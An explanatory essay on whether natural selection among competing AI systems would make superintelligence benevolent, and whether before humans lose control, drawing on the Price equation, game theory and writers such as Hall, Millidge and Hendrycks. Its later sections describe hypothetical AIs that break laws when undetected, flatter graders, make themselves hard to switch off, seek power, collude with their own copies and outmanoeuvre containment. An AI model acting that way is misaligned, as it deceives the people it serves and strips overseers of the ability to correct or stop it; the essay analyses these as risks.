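# Will evolution make superintelligent AI benevolent, and would it happen in time?

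## Natural selection, takeoff and the timing question

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, but it does not depend on genes, and several writers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers build many AI systems, derive new ones from old ones, and run the successful ones on more computers. If that process counts as natural selection, evolutionary theory may help predict what advanced AI systems will be like and how they will treat people.

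Some writers expect competition among advanced AIs to favour benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of others, including humans, for its own sake. Others expect the opposite. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most successful systems will tend to be selfish. Still others hold that people must first solve alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct fit what humans intend or what is good for them, whatever selection does later.

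Much of the disagreement concerns takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The Lifeboat Foundation reprints this prediction under the heading "Hard Takeoff". If the human era ends that soon after superhuman intelligence becomes possible, benevolence that spreads among AIs a century later would not help the people alive at the time.

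### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. The rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants is its fitness.
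3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The principles leave out a lot, and Lewontin thought the omissions were important. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection can therefore act on AIs even if they do not fight one another and computing power is plentiful.

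Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, treats GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini as variants, and the line from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as descent. Heredity can be exact, because a developer can copy a model's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and then adjust them. It can also be loose. Hendrycks notes that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, since developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Reproduction is best measured in shares of computing power. A model with many users runs on many machines and brings in money to develop its successor, while a model without users leaves no descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) likewise equates a program's fitness with the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants.

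Meeting the three conditions establishes that selection happens, but very little about what it will produce. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Boudry gives computer viruses as a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but many never mutate and were designed by a programmer.

Whether a variant has an advantage depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules replicated in a simple chemical mixture. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits replication, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. Honesty could likewise give an AI an advantage only where customers can check its answers. Any claim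 that selection favours benevolence therefore applies only to a particular environment, and the environment after takeoff may look nothing like today's market.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, found an equation that makes the idea exact. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

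Here z is the amount of some trait in a parent, and z̄ is the population average. Relative fitness, w, is the parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so w averages one. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The change in the trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change from parent to offspring, with fitter parents counting for more. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants.

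To derive the equation, let q be a parent's present share of the population. Its lineage's next share is qw. The new average is therefore the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all parents, and the old average is the sum of qz. The new average minus the old is E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages one, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose two AI models, A and B, each run on half of the available computing power. On a ten-point scale of restraint, A scores 7 and B scores 3, for an average of 5. Customers prefer B. One generation later, A's descendants run on 40 per cent of the computing power and B's on 60 per cent, so relative fitness is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The selection term is the average of fitness times restraint (wz), which is 4.6, minus the original average restraint of 5, or −0.4. The change in average restraint then depends on whether developers train extra restraint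 into the successors.

| Who adds one point of restraint | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| A's developer only | −0.4 | +0.4 | 5.0 |
| B's developer only | −0.4 | +0.6 | 5.2 |
| Both | −0.4 | +1.0 | 5.6 |

Selection works against restraint in every row, but average restraint still rises in two of them because developers increase it more than the market reduces it. Developers' effort has a larger effect when spent on the popular model. If developers lose the ability to shape successors, or stop trying, the result is the one in the first row.

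*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* divides the total differently, into the covariance of fitness with the offspring's trait and the unweighted average of the parent-offspring differences. In the second row of the table, these terms are −0.5 and +0.5. The total is the same, but the amount attributed to selection depends partly on which version of the equation is used.

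Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. The equation cannot be used to determine whether benevolent AI systems will have a relative fitness of 0.8 or 1.2. A claim either way needs a separate argument about markets, militaries or the behaviour of superhuman agents.

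### Selection, training and design

Selection among AI systems is a different process from training, though the two are easy to confuse. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network so that its outputs score better, and no population of rival systems is necessary. However, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning and natural selection* (2025) describes both processes with the same equation. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, tendencies inside one network compete in something like the evolutionary sense. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, explores when such training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, over behaviour that earns reward without that reasoning. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

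Selection at the two levels can conflict. Lewontin gives the example of a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell. The mutant particles multiply faster than the normal ones, but a fungus with only mutant particles dies, so selection among organisms opposes selection among particles. Similarly, an AI might learn to flatter its grader because this earns reward during training, and the habit might later drive customers to a competitor. But customers might equally like the habit, so we can't predict which finished systems will spread just from knowing what training rewards.

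In deliberate design, a developer, or an AI that writes its own successor, puts a trait in on purpose, and the Price equation counts this as transmission. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, notes in its account of *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, that evolvable AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Selection can still act on designed variants, because they can spread at different rates, and Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not someone picks the winners deliberately. *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Present AI development looks much more like breeding, but whether it would stay that way through takeoff is disputed.

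### Altruism by effect and by motive

Biologists define altruism by its consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour benefits others and reduces its own fitness. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call, for example, helps its neighbours but draws the predator's attention to itself. This counts as evolutionary altruism whatever the monkey intends, if it intends anything. Altruism of motive, which is concern for someone else's welfare for its own sake, is much closer to what people hope for in an AI.

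Altruistic motives and evolutionary altruism can each occur without the other. A parent who loves a child has an altruistic motive, but the care helps spread the parent's own genes, so it is not altruistic in the evolutionary sense. A babysitter who works long hours purely for the money has a selfish motive, but the work is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it helps a stranger's baby survive and leaves the babysitter with fewer children than they would otherwise have had.

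An argument that selection eliminates evolutionary altruism does not show that it eliminates benevolence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober that selection can even produce sincere concern. If good care of children raises fitness, parents who sincerely care may well outreproduce those who pretend to care or don't care, because sincere concern is an effective way to produce caring behaviour. Hendrycks likewise defines selfishness in AI by behaviour that spreads an AI's information at others' expense, and makes no claim about conscious intent. But this distinction alone does not show that evolution would make AI benevolent. Selection favours parental love because children carry their parents' genes, and optimists still need to explain why it would favour concern for humans in an AI.

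Cooperation is a broader notion that covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive and whether or not the individual sacrifices anything. Much of it benefits both parties. For example, an animal that joins a herd lowers its own risk from predators and the other animals' risk too. Such behaviour evolves far more easily than altruism, because an individual that refrains from it is worse off. Cooperation among AIs is therefore only weak evidence that they are benevolent.

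### Intelligence, wisdom and benevolence

In this debate, intelligence roughly means the ability to work out how to reach a goal, whatever that goal is. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a presentation in which Joshua Fox distinguished instrumental benevolence, which an agent shows because others can monitor, punish and reward it, from axiomatic benevolence, which is part of the agent's own goals. Fox argued that superintelligence guarantees neither, because humans may be unable to monitor or punish something much cleverer than they are, and its goals, whether simple or complex, need not include human welfare.

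Wisdom is harder to define, and Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* deliberately leaves its meaning open. An evolutionary argument needs something that selection could act on, so here wisdom means a disposition to act in ways whose benefits appear only over long periods, such as showing restraint, keeping agreements and preparing for rare disasters. Biologists face a similar problem in measuring fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an act can lower an animal's fitness in the short term but raise it over a lifetime, for instance when the beneficiary later returns the favour. Similarly, preparing for a pandemic is a disadvantage in every ordinary year and becomes an advantage only when a pandemic comes.

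An agent can be wise in this sense without being benevolent, like a patient tyrant who honours treaties and stores grain, and a kind agent can be rash. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites Carl Sagan's warning that humanity will destroy itself if it accumulates power without wisdom. An AI population that gained intelligence first, wisdom later and benevolence last would be dangerous for a long time, even if the final state were excellent.

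### The timing argument

The worry about timing can now take a definite form.

1. Natural selection among AI systems favours benevolence in the long run.
2. It does so slowly, or only among agents already far more capable than humans.
3. Humans can lose control of AI before that selection has taken effect.
4. Therefore later selection does not protect the people alive during the change.

"Slowly" in the second premise has to mean over many generations, because selection works through generations. AI generations may be very short, and Hendrycks imagines several of them fitting into minutes. Selection also doesn't always need many generations. Lewontin cites a plant, *Oenothera*, in which one kind of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another. If nothing opposed it, an advantage of that size would cut the frequency of the weaker gene tenfold in about 2.3 generations. If an AI generation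 is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, the same change would take between seven months and a little over two years. The slowness of evolution in nature therefore doesn't support the second premise. Its defenders have to show that benevolence brings only a small advantage, or that the advantage appears late.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that AIs outside human control would harm people, or let them come to harm, before benevolence spreads. That seems likely if the AIs want the same land and energy that people need. The first premise also tacitly assumes that selection continues after takeoff. If there were a single AI with no serious rivals, selection would have little effect.

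The three premises and the added assumption about harm lead to what may be called the late-selection view, that selection favours benevolent AI but mostly after takeoff. Cannon's question of whether non-benevolent superintelligence can persist fits this view well, because a superintelligence that cannot last for ever may still last long enough to do enormous damage. An optimist who thinks evolution will protect people living now has to deny the second or third premise, arguing either that benevolence spreads early or that humans will keep control until it does.

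Hendrycks denies the first premise, but this is not reassuring, because if selection never favours benevolence, it offers no protection early or late. Boudry disputes the third premise, at least for present systems, arguing that humans still decide which AIs companies develop and release.

The align-first view holds that AI must be aligned before takeoff because nothing later will correct a failure in time. It relies on the third premise and the assumption about harm, and it can stay neutral on the first two premises, though its supporters often doubt the first. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness merely correlates with fitness and that many of its details are peculiar to how humans implement it. It warns that a very different mind could fill in those details in ways that humans would not recognise as nice.

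## The case that selection will favour benevolent AI in the long run

Optimists accept that an AI could be brilliant and cruel, but argue that cruel agents tend not to last because they destroy themselves or lose to better cooperators.

### Survival as a filter

Lincoln Cannon, who writes about technology and religion, defended a version of this idea in 2010 in reply to Joshua Fox's argument that superintelligence does not guarantee benevolence. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, Fox and Carl Shulman also argued that an AI is unlikely to adopt kinder goals later, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

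Cannon agreed that engineers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to emerge, but doubted that a superintelligence without it could persist. An AI that sets out to make money or win wars, and wipes out everyone around it, has destroyed the setting in which its goal made sense. Cannon questioned whether something so self-defeating deserves to be called superintelligent. But this argument applies only to goals that depend on others, as making money depends on an economy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't need anybody else.

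Cannon's other argument is about survival and doesn't require any agent to change its goals. Cannon (2013), in *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, argues that any civilisation far beyond ours is probably more benevolent than we are, because otherwise it would not have survived its own technology. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, sets out three possibilities: humanity probably becomes extinct before it becomes superhuman, a superhuman civilisation probably centralises power in a singleton (a single agent or unified order with no serious rival), or superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are. Cannon assumes that we avoid the first two, which leaves compassion. The logic is valid, but it assumes away the two outcomes people worry about most. Cannon acknowledges that the argument doesn't prove compassion and offers it as a reason for trust.

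The survival argument gives little comfort, because most civilisations could die even if most of the survivors were benevolent. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 civilisations are benevolent, and that 80 per cent of the benevolent ones survive their technology but only 10 per cent of the rest do. Of the 45 survivors, 40 would be benevolent, but 55 civilisations would have died. This filter is also weaker than natural selection. It can remove malevolent civilisations, but the survivors don't reproduce, so benevolence can't build up over generations.

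Cannon argues that when great power is decentralised among many parties, they depend on cooperation to an extent "practically indistinguishable from compassion". That may be right about how they would behave, but their motive could still be fear of one another.

### Hall's virtuous machines

J. Storrs Hall is an optimist, but in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he says he thinks evolution will make AIs self-interested. Designs that lead to more copies of themselves become common, even if all they do is make themselves useful so that people buy more of them. Hall's December 2006 lecture *Ethics for Machines* describes how the selection pressure changes when AIs begin to help design their successors. As long as engineers choose which designs to copy, the main pressure is for machines to work better. Once AIs take part, an AI that wants its own ideas in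 the next generation has an advantage.

Evolution can still stabilise morality. When agents recognise one another, cooperation can be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few defectors can't spread through a population of cooperators. But Hall warns that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to return favours.

Hall argues that moral improvement comes mostly from getting smarter. Human genes have barely changed in forty thousand years, yet people have gone from tribes in near-constant war to societies that live in relative peace across a continent. Hall concludes that better ideas made the difference, and that AIs with deeper understanding should improve further. Cheating benefits an agent only in the very short term, and a smarter agent is more likely to see this. As evidence, Hall cites World Bank figures on national wealth, in which intangible capital,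 such as education and the rule of law, makes up 59 per cent of the total in low-income countries and 80 per cent in high-income ones.

These figures suggest that honest societies get rich, but they don't show that honesty benefits each member. Hall's preface, written as a letter to future AIs, has the same gap. The Foresight Institute's *Evolving altruism* reprints Hall's argument that it is better to have a conscience in a society of similar individuals than to be a psychopath among psychopaths. But a selfish AI would also consider being the only psychopath in a conscientious society, an option Hall's comparison omits.

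The link between intelligence and cooperation is at least testable. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, another optimistic essay, lists evidence that would change its author's mind, including experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems defect more often.

Hall doesn't want to rely on evolution, though. In the preface, Hall tells the AIs that they would evolve morality "in the long run", but hopes that they will learn it from humans and avoid a lot of "conflict and carnage". This is close to the late-selection view. Hall expects about a decade between the first general AIs able to improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than humans, and wants developers to start AIs off with traits that they would keep while improving themselves. These traits are love of knowledge, self-interest, long planning horizons and the ability to give others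 a guarantee of trustworthiness. Hall doesn't list concern for others, but expects moral conduct to follow from the listed traits.

### When cheating stops paying

Hall and later optimists rely on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

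Repetition changes this. Let p be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose that both players respond to any defection by defecting for ever. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3p + 3p² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − p). A player who defects now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

Two completely selfish players can therefore keep cooperating if the chance of meeting again is at least one half.

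With permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, is milder. It opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. However, an exploiter can defect, cooperate while taking the punishment, and defect again, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The chance of another round has to be at least two thirds for steady cooperation to do as well as this.

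In evolutionary versions of the tournament, higher-scoring programs become more common in the next generation. Hall describes a "moral ladder" on which a successful new strategy is often just slightly nicer than the population around it. Much nicer strategies "get eaten alive" when put into an early and brutal population.

In games that last ten rounds on average, two permanent defectors score 10 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector scores 9, because it loses the first round, so a lone tit-for-tat player does worse than everyone else. But two tit-for-tat players score 30 each. If tit-for-tat players meet each other in more than one of every 21 games, they average more than 10 and begin to spread. Cooperation can therefore start with a small group, provided its members meet one another often enough.

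All this assumes that players always notice cheating. Suppose instead that a player notices each defection with probability d, and retaliates permanently when it does. A defector gains 2 points now and, if noticed, loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperation holds when p is at least 1/(1 + d).

| Chance that the partner notices a defection | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
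|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% |

AIs that can inspect one another closely could thus cooperate in situations where humans would cheat.

### From competition to values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the fullest version of the optimistic case in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk delivered in San Diego in December 2025. The talk responds to the worry, which the blogger Scott Alexander made famous in "Meditations on Moloch", that competition will eliminate every value except growth. On this view, if AIs copy themselves until resources run short, those that spend anything on other goals will lose.

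Millidge replies that humans evolved under this same sort of competition and still have values, so the worry must be mistaken somewhere. He thinks it overlooks coalitions. When individuals fight one another, a few who band together become much stronger than any of the rest, so competition rewards the ability to form groups. But members can take a group's benefits without contributing, so lasting groups need ways to detect and punish defection.

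Millidge argues that many human drives help sustain cooperation. Affection and friendship keep people helping each other. Anger makes people punish cheats even when letting the matter go would be easier. Millidge thinks even envy helps, by making it harder for any one person to become powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Societies built on these drives by teaching each new generation abstract values such as duty, honour and justice, which thinkers distilled into theories such as utilitarianism. Liberalism let people with different beliefs work together, and Millidge notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

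If values arise in this way, a society of AIs might develop similar ones. Many mammals have something like affection and play, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so cooperation can't depend on anything unique to humans. Language models also have a head start, because they learn from texts in which people have set out their values.

The argument explains cooperation much better than it predicts the exact form cooperation will take. One commenter on the transcript objects that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Such creatures would cooperate, but we might not like what they cared about. So the argument may show that AIs will have some social values without showing that they will have ours.

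### Why one ruthless design might not take over

Coalitions take time to form, so Millidge also needs a reason why a single ruthless design wouldn't take over first. He points to plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Yet no super-plankton has replaced the others, because growth brings diminishing returns, energy spent on one ability is not available for another, and each new species creates opportunities for others.

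The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a variant depends on how common it is. When one species becomes abundant, other species gain more from learning to exploit or resist it, so the abundant species loses some of its advantage. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties unite against whoever is winning. His companion essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), draws the same lesson from strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who leads against the computer keeps extending that lead until they win, but human opponents usually form an alliance against the leader, and can win together even if the leader could beat any one of them alone.

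Biologists' hawk-dove game shows how far frequency dependence supports the optimist's case. Two AIs compete for a resource worth 4 points. A "hawk" fights for it, while a "dove" shares it with another dove but gives way to a hawk. Two doves get 2 points each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4, leaving the dove with nothing. When two hawks fight, one gains 4 and the other loses 10, for an average of −3. Hawks do well when they are rare, because nearly every AI they meet gives way. In a population made up almost entirely of hawks, a dove does better than they do because it avoids fights. The two types do equally well when hawks make up 40 per cent of the population.

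The ruthless type doesn't take over in this game, but it doesn't disappear either, because frequency dependence protects any type that is rare. Millidge's argument therefore still needs the coalitions and their punishments to show that selection favours benevolence and not just variety.

### The conditions for cooperative values

Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The talk lists these conditions, which human societies have more or less met, and discusses whether AIs would meet them too.

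| Condition | How AIs might meet it | How AIs might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions restrain an AI that is stronger than any one rival | One AI becomes stronger than all its rivals together |
| Positive-sum dealings | Trade and specialisation benefit both sides | AIs with single, opposed goals have little to trade |
| Memory and reputation | AIs remember one another's conduct for as long as they exist | Agents merge and copy themselves, so it is unclear who did what |
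| Good communication | AIs exchange internal states directly instead of words | Signals between stars take years |
| Defection that others can punish | AIs read one another's code or internal states | Perfect monitoring makes defection impossible and values against it unnecessary |
| Limited computation | Calculating every case costs too much, so AIs follow general rules | AIs can afford to work out each time whether cheating pays |

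Long lives appear to favour cooperation, because they extend the repeated game and remove the final round, in which everyone would defect. But Millidge notes that an immortal AI might also pursue one goal for ever, which would leave less room for bargaining than humans have with each other, because humans want many things.

Limited computation is the least obvious condition. In Millidge's view, a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" sums up much game theory. Stealing usually provokes retaliation, and people can't reliably pick out the exceptions, so they do better by following the rule. An AI that could pick them out wouldn't need the rule. Millidge imagines AIs endlessly calculating the best moment to defect, and perhaps finding that it never comes. They might build something that looks like a civilisation without having values in the moral philosopher's sense.

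Another commenter thinks the problem is more basic, because friendship that an agent keeps up only for its usefulness is fragile, whether it rests on habit or on calculation each time. People quickly abandon habits that stop working. For example, someone who has walked the same way for decades will change gait at once in high heels. If cooperation stopped being useful, an AI that calculated each time would betray its allies immediately, and one that cooperated out of habit would do so soon afterwards.

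I think the optimist's best answer combines Millidge's point about monitoring with Hall's suggestion that an AI could publish the source code of its utility function, the part that determines what it wants. If partners can read motives as well as behaviour, they can distinguish an AI that values loyalty from one that merely finds it useful. They would have good reason to prefer the first, especially in deals where betrayal might one day benefit the AI. Selection could then favour real concern, because faking it would no longer work. This is a plausible route from cooperation to benevolence, but it favours concern for the partners who do the inspecting. Humans may lack the skill to inspect a superintelligence, and they may have little to offer it.

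Millidge also expects some groups of AIs to merge. Empires stop growing partly because a general may rebel or an official may keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Minds might then combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals. Millidge argues that if the larger mind grows by attracting members, its values need broad appeal, and an obsession with paperclips would put most minds off. A commenter points out that the larger mind might have to concede little to attract members. A mind that wants staples and holds 1 per cent of the bargaining power could join a paperclip-obsessed mind in return for a 1 per cent weight on staples, leaving 99 per cent for paperclips. Voluntary merger would then preserve values roughly in proportion to power. If all the minds merged into one, there would be no competition left between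 them.

### Survival by identifying with all life

Davey Morse's essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* starts from two assumptions that most pessimists would accept: superintelligence will become self-interested, and any fixed values that humans give it will eventually fade, because systems without those values will survive better. Morse therefore looks for a form of self-interest that would be good for people, and argues that it depends on how an AI defines its self.

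An AI that identifies with its hardware and software will compete ruthlessly for resources. Morse grants that this may be the winning strategy over periods of about ten years. Over centuries or longer, hardware, software and goals all change, and only the striving to survive stays constant in whatever endures. An AI that identified with that striving might recognise it in other living things and come to regard them as part of itself. Morse calls this identifying with all life and thinks AIs that do it may last longest, but admits to being uncertain.

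The supporting argument is that biodiversity helps life survive catastrophes. When an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, smaller mammals and fish survived and their descendants repopulated the Earth. An AI that identified with all life would want other organisms to carry on if a catastrophe wiped out digital minds.

I think the example counts against the conclusion. The survival of mammals did nothing for the dinosaurs. A dinosaur lineage that had protected small mammals would have left no more dinosaurs after the impact than one that ate them. An AI gains from the survival of other life only if it already counts that life as itself, and the argument was supposed to explain why selection would lead it to do so.

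In a revised version of the argument, keeping humans alive might benefit the AI's own lineage. Suppose a solar storm or a computer virus disabled every AI, and surviving humans could repair the machines and restart them from backups. Only AIs that had kept humans alive would come back. This gives a superintelligence some reason to keep people around, but a few thousand technicians might be enough, and well-protected repair robots might do the job better.

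Even the original version covers life in general, with no special place for humans. Cannon warned in 2010 against confusing general benevolence with human survival, and commenters on Morse's essay make the same point. A loving superintelligence might replace people with insects if it counted individuals, or with more superintelligence if it weighted them by intelligence or sentience. One commenter suggests that an AI could respect the autonomy of all existing beings, which might take only a token share of its resources. Another sees no reason why universal love would guarantee humans even the place they have now. Morse replies that the exact definition of love matters less at first than getting early systems to think far ahead.

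Morse therefore wants laboratories to influence systems that are beginning to modify themselves and plan their own survival, before they become too capable to influence. Developers would encourage these systems to simulate centuries ahead and to identify with all life. If several superintelligences emerge together, one that follows this advice might outcompete or convert the ruthless ones. Morse also urges laboratories to build loving systems as quickly as possible.

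Long-term thinking is not enough to ensure that selection favours benevolent AI. An AI might decide to eliminate its rivals early because it cares about the next million years. If ruthless systems win the first ten years, they may use that time to prevent any loving competitor from ever getting started.

### What Millidge advises

Millidge says he has no good answers about what humans should do in a world of many AIs, only preliminary ones. The first is to align as many AIs as possible. The proportions matter because a large majority of AIs that don't want the world turned into paperclips has every reason to unite against one that does. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* adds that whether this works depends on the balance between attack and defence. If attack is much easier, one rogue AI can do immense damage whatever the majority wants.

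Alignment also needn't be perfect or uniform. People will align AIs to different things, and Millidge thinks this could work out if the AIs' values overlap enough and the shared values include treating humans decently. He recommends experimenting with different approaches. The companion essay similarly argues that developers get only one attempt with a singleton, but with many AIs of comparable power they can learn from mistakes with the first and do better with the second and third. Alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have produced a working method for GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that work reasonably well.

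This is the most useful part of the case for people alive now, because it doesn't require waiting for evolution to make AIs kind. But it works only if humans can survive the early failures and later competition doesn't undo the corrections. The companion essay treats such competition as a serious danger, because AIs that spend part of their resources helping humans may grow more slowly than AIs that don't, and even AIs that start out aligned may drift as they learn from one another.

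Millidge's last suggestion is to bring humans into the society of AIs. Speech is far too slow for this, so he proposes brain-computer interfaces that could connect human thought directly to the internal representations of AI systems. People might then take part in the coalitions. One commenter was surprised by this recommendation. In the worlds Millidge describes, the commenter expects that humans will already be dead and that the interesting cooperation will start only after the bad players have lost.

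## The case that selection favours selfish AI, and the reply that AI is domesticated

Hall and Millidge expect cooperation to spread because cheats eventually lose their partners. Hendrycks starts from the same kind of competition and expects selfish AIs to win. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition among companies and armed forces may let natural selection override developers' efforts to make AI safe.

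### How competition could reward selfishness

Hendrycks describes a scenario in which companies give AIs open-ended jobs, such as planning a marketing campaign, with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI usually behaves like the others, but can commit a crime when doing so would be profitable and hard to detect. If the company grows faster as a result, its rivals have to copy the AI or lose business. Some developers may still build altruistic AIs, but Hendrycks expects that less altruistic AIs will outcompete them.

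Whether this happens depends on enforcement. Suppose an undetected offence earns a company 10, while a detected one earns nothing and costs 40 in fines. If the chance of detection is d, the average gain is 10(1 − d) − 40d, which is positive only when d is below 20 per cent. If regulators caught a quarter of offences, the same market would select against lawbreaking. The argument is therefore strongest if AIs improve at hiding offences faster than anyone improves at finding them.

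Hendrycks lists other harmful traits that could help an AI spread. An AI built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. An AI that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, which encourages wider use. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is actually useful. Trainers with mistaken beliefs also reward an AI for agreeing with them.

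Meanwhile, developers have given up some of their ability to notice such traits. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned by playing against itself, and language models acquire abilities that their developers don't expect. This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are more selfish, since an opaque AI could still be kind.

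Hendrycks also defines "selfish" broadly, by behaviour, so an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. Selfish AIs in this sense could spread widely without causing a catastrophe. The catastrophic conclusion needs the further assumption, which Hendrycks states explicitly, that AIs will become more intelligent than humans and able to anticipate attempts to contain them.

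### Why the usual routes to altruism may exclude humans

Biologists have proposed several mechanisms to explain how altruism evolves in nature. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms are unlikely to make advanced AIs altruistic towards humans, and may even backfire.

Kinship explains much of the altruism among animals. Under a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is how closely related the two are, b is how much the relative gains and c is how much the helper loses. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Two exact copies of an AI would have an r of 1, but an AI and a human would have an r of 0, so kin selection would not favour helping the human however much the human gained. It could even make copies of an AI intensely loyal to one another at humans' expense.

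Reciprocity doesn't require kinship. An AI that gives up c to help someone, and has a chance p of receiving b in return, gains on average if pb > c. Today humans supply AIs with electricity, chips and money. If human help is worth 10 to an AI and the AI must give up 2 to earn it, the AI breaks even with a 20 per cent chance of getting it. But if machines can do the same work and human help is worth only 1, the AI loses even when the return is guaranteed. Hendrycks points out that selfish people still depend on other people to get what they want, whereas AIs may eventually not depend on anyone.

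Reputation can extend reciprocity to those who can't repay a favour, because onlookers reward the helper. An AI might treat humans well so that other AIs trust it, but this works only if the other AIs care how it treats humans. For example, people rarely lose business partners for eating meat, even though it harms animals.

The remaining route is group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. Humans benefit only if they belong to the winning groups. Varied groups often make better decisions than a single expert, so AIs might want humans as members. Hendrycks accepts that this may be true at first, but not once AIs are better at everything, just as adding toddlers to a jury wouldn't improve its decisions.

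These arguments are weakest for the near future, when humans still run the power stations and chip factories. Reciprocity would protect people before takeoff and fail afterwards, whereas the late-selection view predicts that benevolence would protect them only after takeoff.

Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He suggests designing AIs' motivations carefully, but even the right objectives can't select against all deception, so developers also need to constrain what AIs do and inspect their inner workings. He also suggests institutional remedies, including regulation and an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, in which cooperative AIs jointly restrain selfish ones. The Leviathan resembles Millidge's coalitions, except that people would set it up on purpose.

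Some technologists would welcome AIs as humanity's successors. Hendrycks replies that uncontrolled evolution could be bad for the AIs too, since it might trap them in arms races that waste resources and leave them no better off.

### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a new version of the warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They worry most about a shift from human-controlled breeding to an open ecosystem.

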